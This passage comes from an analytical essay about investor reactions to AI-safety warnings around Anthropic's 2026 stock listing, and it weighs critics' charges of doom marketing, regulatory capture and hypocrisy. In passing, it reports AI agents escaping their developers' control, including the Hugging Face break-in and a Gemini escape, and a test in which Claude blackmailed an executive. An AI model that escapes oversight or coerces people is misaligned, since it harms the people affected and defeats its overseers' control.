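| Nasdaq index | Shares listed on the Nasdaq | −0.56% |

Nvidia alone lost $176.6 billion of market value. The small fall in the Nasdaq index suggests that investors sold shares in a particular group of companies rather than across the market, despite the dramatic headline of The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026).

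The usual explanation for the losses was that AI companies will build fewer data centres and buy fewer chips if they develop models more slowly. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, said people were asking whether companies would cut capital spending, or slow its growth, for the sake of safety. The pattern of losses fits this explanation, because the companies that equip chip factories have more to lose from slower growth than chipmakers do. A chipmaker whose customers keep buying at the same rate still has sales, but it has little reason to expand its factories.

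Analysts at Bernstein, a research firm, thought investors were worrying too much, according to 财新网 (Caixin), in *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). They said that a slowdown is not a pause, that demand for AI chips came more from inference, which means running finished models for customers, and that chips were in short supply anyway. Anthropic's accounts, published six weeks later, don't fit the point about inference well, because answering customers' requests made up only about a quarter of its computing costs in the first half of the year. But Bernstein was describing the whole AI chip market, and Anthropic may not be typical of it.

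Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, also doubted that the calls were necessarily bad news for investors. He told CNBC that it would be different if the companies gave up their IPOs, stopped using more computing power and stopped training models, but "that's not what they're saying", Randall reported. So far he has been right about what they would do, as Anthropic carried on with its listing and signed more computing contracts after the essay.

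Luria could be right even though the shares fell, because a share price can fall when investors think a harmful event has become slightly more likely but still don't expect it. Suppose a real slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by 30%. A fall of 3.36% would then mean that investors thought a slowdown had become about 11 percentage points more likely, since 11.2% of 30% is 3.36%. The 30% is only an illustration, but it shows how the fall could be modest even if investors thought a slowdown would be very costly, as long as they also thought it probably wouldn't happen.

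Some of the selling had also started earlier. Nvidia's shares fell 8.32% over the five trading days ending 14 September, which implies a fall of about 5% before the essay appeared. They had jumped 8.74% on 27 August, when the company forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, so some investors may have been taking profits. Others may have been reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that week. SoftBank's fall is especially hard to interpret because Altman put off OpenAI's IPO on the day Amodei published his essay. SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI, so the delay alone could have caused its shares to fall.

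Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, praised Coxon's courage that day but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. Nvidia had a lot to lose if customers believed they had to choose between the two.

The September fall is reasonable evidence that investors thought a slowdown would hurt the companies that supply AI developers. It is much weaker evidence of what they thought about the developers themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares and SpaceX earns much of its money from rockets and satellites. The essay did not increase enthusiasm for AI shares in general, as Anthropic would have wanted two months before selling its own. But investors who sold Nvidia shares could still have come to think more highly of Anthropic.

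### Demand for the offering

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the number of shares. The total value of investors' orders does not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell how far demand exceeded supply. Altman said in the week of the listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), but OpenAI planned to sell its own shares in 2027, so he was hardly neutral.

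Investors showed no obvious alarm at the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus when the company published it on 26 October. CNA's *Wall St rises as Anthropic's IPO filing sharpens focus on AI trade* (2026) reported that the main US indexes edged up that day, led by technology shares. But Amodei and his staff had already described the main dangers in public, so investors learned little from the warnings. Investors were also seeing Anthropic's detailed accounts for the first time, in a week full of company results and with a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates coming up.

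Advisor Perspectives' *The Anthropic IPO Is Spreading a Case of FOMO. Ignore It* (2026) described investors who were drawn to the shares by fear. They expected AI to destroy jobs, companies and perhaps whole industries. They reasoned that if Anthropic might be one of the few companies to survive, it would be foolish not to own some of it, whatever they thought of the technology. The shares would work a little like insurance, because someone who lost a job to AI would at least own part of the company that benefited.

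That reasoning applies to economic disruption but not to the worst dangers in the prospectus. Shares would be worthless if AI wiped out humanity, and an AI that escaped Anthropic's control would probably ruin the company too. So a warning about jobs could attract buyers, but a warning about extinction could do so only as a sign of how powerful the technology is.

The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion under discussion in September. Nobody knows whether Amodei's warnings lowered the valuation, but there are simpler explanations for the difference. The higher figure came from preliminary talks, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, and AI shares were doing badly by the time the company set its price. Companies also tend to set the offering price low enough to leave investors room for a gain.

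### The first day of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, which put the company on track for a valuation of $2 trillion (Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The shares fell to about $97 within roughly half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion.

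The investors who had received shares at $83 were ahead by $14.17 a share. For the whole offering, their gain on paper was:

$14.17 × 980 million ≈ $13.9 billion

This is also roughly how much more the sellers could have raised by charging the closing price, and nearly all of it would have gone to Anthropic. The same calculation at the opening price gives $27.9 billion, but Anthropic could hardly have sold 980 million shares at a price that lasted less than an hour.

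First-day gains are normal because underwriters usually price an offering below where they expect the shares to trade. The 17% gain is therefore weak evidence that talk of danger, or anything else in particular, had made investors eager.

The rest of the market fell that day, with the S&P 500 down 2.03% and the Nasdaq Composite down 2.23%, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). AI shares rose in the morning on excitement about the debut, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Wall Street rallies toward its first gain in 6 days* (2026), but fell back later. Investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December and were worried about a crisis at Nvidia. A short seller, which profits when a share falls, had also just announced a bet against AMD.

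Whether Anthropic did well that day depends on the starting price. Its shares gained 17% from the offer price while the market fell, but the company and its banks had chosen that price the evening before. The shares lost about 13% from the first price that buyers and sellers set on the exchange. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, warned against reading much into the day's trading in either direction, because investors were selling other shares to make room for Anthropic.

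SpaceX is the closest comparison. It also builds frontier models but gave investors far fewer pages of warnings, and its value rose by at least 13% on its first day of trading. That was fairly similar to Anthropic's first-day gain, so there is no sign that Anthropic's stronger warnings deterred or attracted buyers. But SpaceX sold its shares five months earlier, in a different market, and some of its buyers mainly wanted to invest in its rocket business.

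### Below the offer price

Anthropic's shares soon lost their first-day gain. On 24 November they fell as much as 13%, to below $76, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). That was 34% below their peak of $115. The cause was unclear. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, said investors were "adding risk" elsewhere. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, connected the slump to a scandal surrounding Nvidia's Huang.

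The recovery began before Anthropic announced the training delay. On Friday 27 November, its shares rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq Composite gained 2.31%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). Chip shares also rose. Anthropic's shares had just moved by more than 10% on two separate days without any major safety announcement from the company, which matters for judging what happened on Monday.

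| Time | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Lowest point, following week | $73.85 | −11% |
| 27 November, close | about $91.88 | +11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | about $121.04 | +46% |
| 4 December, 9:47 am in New York | $114.44 | +38% |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) gives the low point and the close on 30 November. The closes on 27 November and 3 December were each calculated from the percentage change reported for the next trading day.

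### The rise on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, the S&P 500 0.64% and the Dow Jones 0.09%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), so the rising market explains only a small part of the gain. The increase of $14.57 a share added about $191 billion to the company's value, based on the 13.1 billion shares assumed in the prospectus.

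*"AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등"···앤트로픽, 하루 새 시총 252조원 증가* (김, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Newsway, presented the rise in Anthropic's share price as a sign that AI investors had begun to value safety and trustworthiness as well as performance. This is possible, since a careful company may be less likely to cause an expensive accident or provoke harsh regulation, and business customers may trust it more. Investors could also have been relieved that Amodei was asking them to accept a delay of only six weeks, which would not affect the models already earning money.

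But the rumours that Anthropic had defeated encryption were spreading at the same time, helped by a cryptic post from one of its security engineers. More than three hours before US trading opened, the German financial site finanzen.net reported that the shares were rising and linked the rise to this speculation (*Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind*, 2026). Reuters reported later that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. Tangermann thought the rumour was the main reason for the rise, though not the only one.

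The timing helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Nolan reported that the shares were up about 7% when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. More than half of the day's gain therefore came later. Traders usually respond quickly to public announcements, so the later gain is easier to explain by the continuing news about encryption, or by investors following a rising price, than by an essay published before the market opened.

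However, the encryption research Anthropic published on Monday evening had little immediate importance. If the rumour had been the only reason for the rise, the shares should have dropped once investors knew this. They still had not lost their gains on Tuesday morning, according to *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026). Some buyers may have been impressed by the research anyway, or may have had other reasons to keep their shares.

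Chip shares fell in September because investors feared that AI companies would slow down and buy less. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed a training run but cancelled none of its computing contracts, and chip shares rose. Investors had apparently not concluded that Anthropic would need fewer chips, or that its rivals would also slow down. This fits Luria's argument that a slowdown would worry the market only if it cut into spending.

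Anthropic's share price did not fall on the day it announced a short delay, but that does not show that the delay raised the price. A longer delay might have had a very different effect. Anthropic may not lose many customers during a six-week delay, but a six-month delay would give OpenAI and Google time to win them over.

The shares kept rising for the rest of the week. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost), reported that they reached a record $124.17 on 4 December before dropping to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. Even after that drop, Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion on the broader count of its shares, slightly more than the figure discussed in September.

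By then investors had another reason to buy, because Anthropic was due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, on 21 December. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, suggested that this could push the shares even higher. Funds that track the index have to buy shares in any company that joins it, so other investors may buy early, hoping to sell to them, whatever they think about AI safety.

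## Is the danger a selling point?

Amodei warned the public that AI could become catastrophic while his company was preparing to sell the public its shares. Critics have used this to accuse Anthropic of at least four different things:

- The warnings advertise how powerful its models are.
- The warnings invite rules that would burden its rivals.
- The warnings are hypocritical, because Anthropic keeps spending enormous sums on more capable models.
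- Anthropic hurried to list its shares before bad news about AI could lower the price.

Critics often make several of these accusations at once, but it is hard to argue both that Anthropic's warnings are advertising and that the company rushed its listing. If danger makes the shares more attractive to investors, news of dangerous AI should have helped Anthropic, and the company had no reason to hurry.

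In a September article for InvestmentNews, Randall called the gap between Amodei's rhetoric and Anthropic's commercial momentum "hard to ignore". Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown more than sevenfold in seven months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company was signing huge computing contracts. Randall was criticising this inconsistency, and did not suggest that the warnings helped to sell the shares. The article treated the calls for a slowdown as a worry for investors.

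A week later, in National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* (2026), the economist Dean Baker contrasted OpenAI, which had postponed its listing, with Anthropic, which seemed determined to "rush full speed ahead". He thought the reason was easy to see from the news about "dysfunctional AI", which included the Hugging Face break-in, several other cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, and an escape by Google's Gemini. On this view, danger makes the shares harder to sell.

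### Do the warnings advertise the product?

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the fullest case that the danger is a selling point in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that the most valuable companies in history have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, because nothing else would justify the capital they raise, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. The companies also need people to use AI throughout their work and private lives, which he says people will do only if they think it is extremely capable. In his view, an AI that could wipe out civilisation would seem capable enough to handle everyday tasks such as work emails.

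Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not".

Trent, a technology writer, joked that Anthropic already has a marketing department called "existential risk". Bloomberg reported in June that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they're bad. In October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" ahead of the IPO and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026).

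Fortune (2026) had described a subtler benefit in January. In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei repeatedly cited Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out how the model should behave, as a protection against dangers ranging from bioterrorism to loss of control. The constitution also helps distinguish Claude from its competitors. Fortune thought Amodei's remedies suited Anthropic's brand, but did not think he was insincere. This is a more plausible way for warnings to make money, because a reputation for being careful gives a bank a reason to prefer Claude to ChatGPT, which a general fear of AI does not.

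Anthropic denies that it warns people for commercial reasons. In a June interview carried by The Edge Singapore, co-founder Jack Clark said the company speaks out because "the world needs to know the truth about what's happening". In the September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit".

In January Amodei had also argued that money pushes AI companies in the opposite direction. He expected the trillions of dollars a year at stake to tempt their leaders to play down the risks and hide warning signs, Axios reported. His example of something a company might prefer to hide was a test in which Claude had blackmailed an executive, which Anthropic had disclosed. Tobacco and oil companies did not advertise the harm their products caused, but the comparison with AI is limited because that harm did not imply that the products were useful.

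These denials cannot settle much, because a cynical company would issue them too. The warnings have the same weakness as evidence. Suppose a sincere company in Anthropic's position would publish such warnings with a probability of 90%, and a cynical one that hoped to profit from them with a probability of 60%. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely would then put the chance that Anthropic is sincere at:

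0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

The probabilities are made up, but they show why a warning that might be profitable should not change anyone's mind much. Evidence is more useful if a cynical company would have been unlikely to produce it.

Amodei's fears about AI began long before he had anything to sell, which is evidence that he did not invent them to sell something. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a debate about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. The record runs to 62 pages. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the most detailed defence of the warnings by someone outside the companies.

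Alexander also traces Amodei's interest in coordination to 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI. That year, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped rival developers could be made to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which they would neglect safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

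The central idea of the September essay is about nine years older than the listing, and at least one colleague apparently could not see how it would make money. This is strong evidence that Amodei did not make up the danger for investors. It is weaker evidence about why he published in September 2026, since someone can hold a belief for years and still choose a profitable moment to repeat it.

But Anthropic raised private money in May 2026, filed for its IPO in June and sold its shares in November, so a critic could have called an essay published in almost any month that year suspiciously timed. Musk's and Altman's timing fits the theory badly. Musk endorsed the essay three months after SpaceX had sold its shares, and Altman endorsed it on the day *Fortune* published his remark that an IPO would be ill-advised. Both still owned or ran companies that would need more capital, so they could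 still have had a financial motive. Karpf thinks that Amodei believes what he writes, but that the same cannot be said of Altman or Musk.

The advertising theory also predicts that the warnings will come mainly from people with something to gain. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority.

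Several people also gave up money or a senior job to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried.

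Alexander concludes that company employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or people who have left. His evidence does not quite establish this, because the survey did not compare these groups and the people who resigned are a few striking cases. Alexander is also not neutral, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. But he only needs to show that many people with no shares to sell believe in the danger. If they do, Anthropic's leaders could easily believe in it too.

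Current Anthropic employees are less clear evidence, because an alignment researcher may have no sales role but usually owns shares. Even so, what some of them wrote would make poor advertising. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, added to his estimate of more than 10% that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, Randall reported. Coxon had accused the company of gambling with people's lives, and Amodei then replied that he agreed with him more than he disagreed. A marketing department would want customers to hear that the product is powerful and that Anthropic has it under control, but Hubinger's and Amodei's statements cast doubt on that control.

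Specialists in share sales did not seem to think the risk of extinction would attract investors either. Two days before Amodei's essay, Semafor called the possibility of ending civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor".

Amodei was also taking a financial risk by publishing. Anthropic went on to sell about 956 million new shares, so each dollar off the price would have cost it about $956 million. He asked for slower growth in the essay, and other AI shares fell on the next trading day. If he was trying to push the price up, he would have done better to describe the danger without asking for a slowdown.

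None of this rules out Serazio's milder claim that sincere warnings also help sell the product. A warning can do that and still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suggest that people who think AI may kill everyone and people who think the bosses are trying to fool everyone could both be right. They also quote Hinton, who called a 10% chance "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

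In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the left-wing news site The Intercept, Lennard (2026) asked whether the warnings were hype to attract investment but thought it a waste of time to speculate about what the executives believed. She objected that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing existing harms, and pointed out that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Attention is limited, and a company would rather answer questions about a future swarm of agents than about its water use. But Anthropic lost government business over its dispute with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are among the present-day uses that worry critics like Lennard. That is hard to explain if the aim was to keep such subjects out of the news.

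### Would the rules mainly burden rivals?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the accusation of regulatory capture in 2023, before the listing, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published by his firm, a16z. He borrowed an idea that economists drew from Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from it because it removed their lawful competitors. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source models.

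Andreessen had an interest of his own, since his firm invests in start-ups that would have to follow the rules. But the idea is useful because it can apply even when the Baptists are right and the bootleggers are telling the truth. Both groups can support the same law, and one person can have both motives.

In 2026, critics on the left and right made similar arguments but blamed different people. On the right, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, described the warnings as an attempt to create an "industry cartel" that would avoid financial collapse by becoming too big to fail. He thought Democrats would go along in return for influence over what AI presents as true. In a National Review post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) complained that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company.

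On the left, Atal Ahmadzai argued in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that companies were orchestrating a panic to get regulation that would protect existing power rather than the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Noah thought Trump was a fool to say that no regulation was necessary, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Strom suspected a route to government control, while Noah and Ahmadzai worried about regulation too friendly to business, but all three objected to letting the companies write the rules.

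Regulation can help a large company even when everyone has to follow it. If a law required each developer to spend $50 million a year on tests, Anthropic, which had revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone, would hardly notice the expense. A start-up with revenue of $200 million a year would have to spend a quarter of it on the tests. Investors might then refuse to fund the start-up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor.

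The design of the law can reduce this effect. Amodei's June proposal included a threshold of computing power, and a start-up that stayed below it would pay nothing. For a start-up that spent, say, $1 billion on training a model, the tests would add 5% to the cost. The effect on smaller companies would therefore depend heavily on where legislators set the threshold and whether they raise it as computing gets cheaper.

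In January, Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that rules often backfire and should be simple and no more burdensome than necessary. That is a reasonable principle, but a company seeking regulatory capture could also endorse it, since light rules that it already follows would suit it.

Karpf argued that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring competitors to adopt the tests and audits it already has. Karpf preferred an approach he credited to Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, in which the agency would enforce existing law more aggressively and hold AI companies responsible for harm.

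Anthropic's record partly fits Karpf's description. The company committed itself to embedded evaluators and then asked governments to require them everywhere. However, a company that sincerely wanted a safety rule would probably do the same, because trying the rule first shows that it is workable. A company seeking regulatory capture, unlike a sincere one, would be expected to avoid or oppose rules that would hurt it, and to ask for favours such as immunity from lawsuits.

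| What a company seeking capture would probably do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Propose rules it already follows | Did so with embedded evaluators |
| Ask for protection from competition law | Amodei asked for government support for coordination that antitrust law makes difficult |
| Seek a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws | A leaked draft bill would have overridden much state law, but Amodei later wanted states free to be stricter in most areas |
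| Seek protection from lawsuits | Amodei opposed weakening companies' liability for harm |
| Avoid rules that restrict its own best models | Amodei proposed a waiting period, and a government power to block training and internal use |

The first two rows support the accusation and the last two count against it. The waiting period is especially hard to explain under the capture theory, because it would most hurt the companies that rely most on AI to do their research, including Anthropic. A speed limit is harder to classify, because it would restrain Anthropic but could also protect its position among the leading companies.

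The timing of the proposals complicates the comparison. Amodei made his toughest ones on 30 November, after Anthropic had sold its shares and after critics had spent months accusing it of regulatory capture. He may have been answering those critics. Anthropic also risks little by proposing rules that Congress is unlikely to pass. A better test will come if legislators take up the waiting period or the liability rules and Anthropic has to decide whether to lobby for them.

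Capture also requires a cooperative government, which Anthropic lacked for most of the year. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, Trump had called the premise of pacing a conspiracy, and Terry reported that Amodei's ideas had met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Alexander thought the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb" if real. The September events give that view some support, though companies sometimes pursue foolish strategies and governments can change their positions. By the end of September, the same administration had signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies.

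Karpf also objected to the evaluators themselves, who he thought would have reasons not to upset Anthropic. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors pay their best engineers tens or hundreds of millions. He expected evaluators with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the money, to end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, he argued, the money would come from funders who were deeply invested in the company. Karpf compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

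This kind of capture could happen even if Amodei wants strict evaluators. Anthropic bars evaluators from owning its shares, but they can still hope for a job there. Banning them from joining the company for a year or two after an evaluation would help. So would funding them through a levy that a public body collects from all frontier developers and distributes. METR's November assessments were critical enough to suggest that capture had not happened yet. But METR's team had been at Anthropic for only a few weeks, whereas Arthur Andersen had audited Enron for years before the relationship failed.

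### Are the warnings hypocritical?

Randall's article made this accusation mildly, by setting Amodei's call for a slowdown beside Anthropic's computing contracts and leaving readers to draw the conclusion. Karpf went further, accepting that Amodei's concern was genuine but arguing that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

In *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (2026), the socialist economist Grace Blakeley argued that the founders and investment bankers were certain to profit while everyone else bore the risk. She added that Amodei was reportedly set to sell about $250 million of his shares. At the final price of $83, that would be about three million shares, or roughly an eighth of what existing holders sold in the IPO.

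If the report is right, Amodei had a direct personal interest in what investors thought of Anthropic that autumn. But this is weak evidence of what he believed, because people whose wealth is mostly in one company often sell some shares as soon as they can, whether they expect the company to succeed, fail or cause a disaster.

Amodei answers that Anthropic has always tried to find a "middle way". In the September essay he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be "reckless". Anthropic therefore set out to show that a company could be careful and still succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. By this reasoning, the revenue and computing contracts are part of the plan, because other companies would not follow Anthropic's example if it went bankrupt.

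This answer can excuse almost any amount of growth. If commercial success always serves safety, no contract or product launch could count as going against the warnings. Amodei would need to say in advance what Anthropic would refuse to do for money. His promise in November to postpone pretraining again if alignment and security are not ready partly does this, though he himself will judge whether they are.

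Whether Amodei is a hypocrite depends on which of his demands critics judge him by. His essay asked all the leading companies to accept common limits, but did not promise that Anthropic would follow them alone. Anthropic's spending is consistent with that demand, just as someone can consistently campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra.

But Amodei also wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which does not require an agreement. A company that took this literally would presumably slow down straight away, at least until it understood what had gone wrong. In the weeks after the essay, Anthropic brought in evaluators and added staff to safety work, but it also released a more capable model and signed further leases. The accusation of hypocrisy has some force for the period between September and the training delay that Amodei announced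 at the end of November.

Luria, the analyst at D.A. Davidson, set a much higher standard when he implied that sincere companies would give up their IPOs and stop training. By that standard, nearly everyone who calls for moderation is a fraud. A company can sincerely want AI development to slow down without stopping its own work.

The accusation of hypocrisy is also hard to combine with the accusation of advertising. If a company says "this could kill us" to boast about how powerful its product is, then spending heavily to make the product more powerful is consistent with that boast. The spending is hypocritical only if the warning really meant that the company should hold back.

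A hypocrite's warning can still be correct. If Amodei has failed to follow his own advice, people have less reason to trust his promises, but Anthropic's spending on computing doesn't change how the Hugging Face agents behaved. Similarly, Musk's habit of warning about a race and then joining it isn't evidence about how dangerous the race is.

### Did Anthropic rush to list?

An article published in June made an argument similar to the one Baker later made in the National Memo. *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, raised the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic were hurrying to go public ahead of bad financial news, because their costs and commitments had outgrown their revenue. It suggested that they might always have been racing "against the clock" rather than towards human-level AI.

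On 2 November Matt Scherer, who had just co-written a report on what would happen if the AI bubble burst, published *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (2026). He warned that workers, small investors and retired people would be "left holding the bag" when Anthropic's bills came due. Most of its commitments stretched into the 2030s, and nobody had formally audited its results for 2026. Companies commonly publish unaudited figures for part of a year, so the lack of an audit alone is not a sign of haste. The SEC does not judge whether shares are a good buy, so Scherer's request was unlikely to succeed even if his financial worries were justified.

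Anthropic came closest to answering this in June, when it said the sale would depend on market conditions. In other words, it intended to sell at a good moment, as most companies do. That is hard to distinguish from selling before conditions get worse.

The dates do not fit Baker's explanation very well. Anthropic submitted its draft registration seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted the filing. It could have given Anthropic a reason to speed up, but the listing slipped from October, when investors had expected it, to late November. The delay meant that Anthropic had to show investors its third-quarter results, in which revenue growth slowed sharply and operating profit turned into a loss. A company desperate to sell shares before bad news arrived would have tried to do so before those figures were ready.

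Anthropic also published some of the bad news itself, telling investors about its own models' break-ins and the gaps in its safeguards before it set the share price. It deserves limited credit for candour, because securities law required it to disclose anything important that it already knew. Under the same law, a company may sell shares before something bad happens, but the strongest version of the accusation, that Anthropic sold them while hiding something bad that had already happened, would be illegal if true. Baker did not allege that Anthropic had done this.

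People who expect a collapse also tend to sell as much of their own stock as they can. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of shares in the IPO, less than 3% of the total. Banks usually limit how much insiders can sell in an offering and for some months afterwards, so the small sale is only modest evidence of confidence. The amount the founders and staff sell once those limits end will be better evidence. So far, shareholders would have done better to keep their shares than to sell them in the IPO. The price fell below the offer price within a week, but by 3 December it was 46% above it.

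Baker returned to the subject on the day trading began, with an argument about revenue that had little to do with danger. In *Welcome to Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), he doubted that enough customers would ever pay for frontier models to cover Anthropic's computing costs. He thought most businesses and individuals would be satisfied with cheaper AI, and Chinese models that rivalled Anthropic's best were already cheap and getting cheaper.

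He thought stock prices often have little to do with reality, so he did not conclude that the shares would fall. His example was Musk's car company, Tesla, which was also worth about $1.5 trillion but expected a profit of only around $3.2 billion in 2026, close to what a toothpaste maker or a cruise line earns. At that rate, Tesla would take almost 470 years to earn its market value.

If Anthropic was in a hurry to list, slowing growth and cheap competitors explain it better than escaped agents do. Customers who can switch at short notice threaten its revenue every quarter. A company with such large bills ahead would also want to raise money while investors still believed that only a few firms could build the best models.
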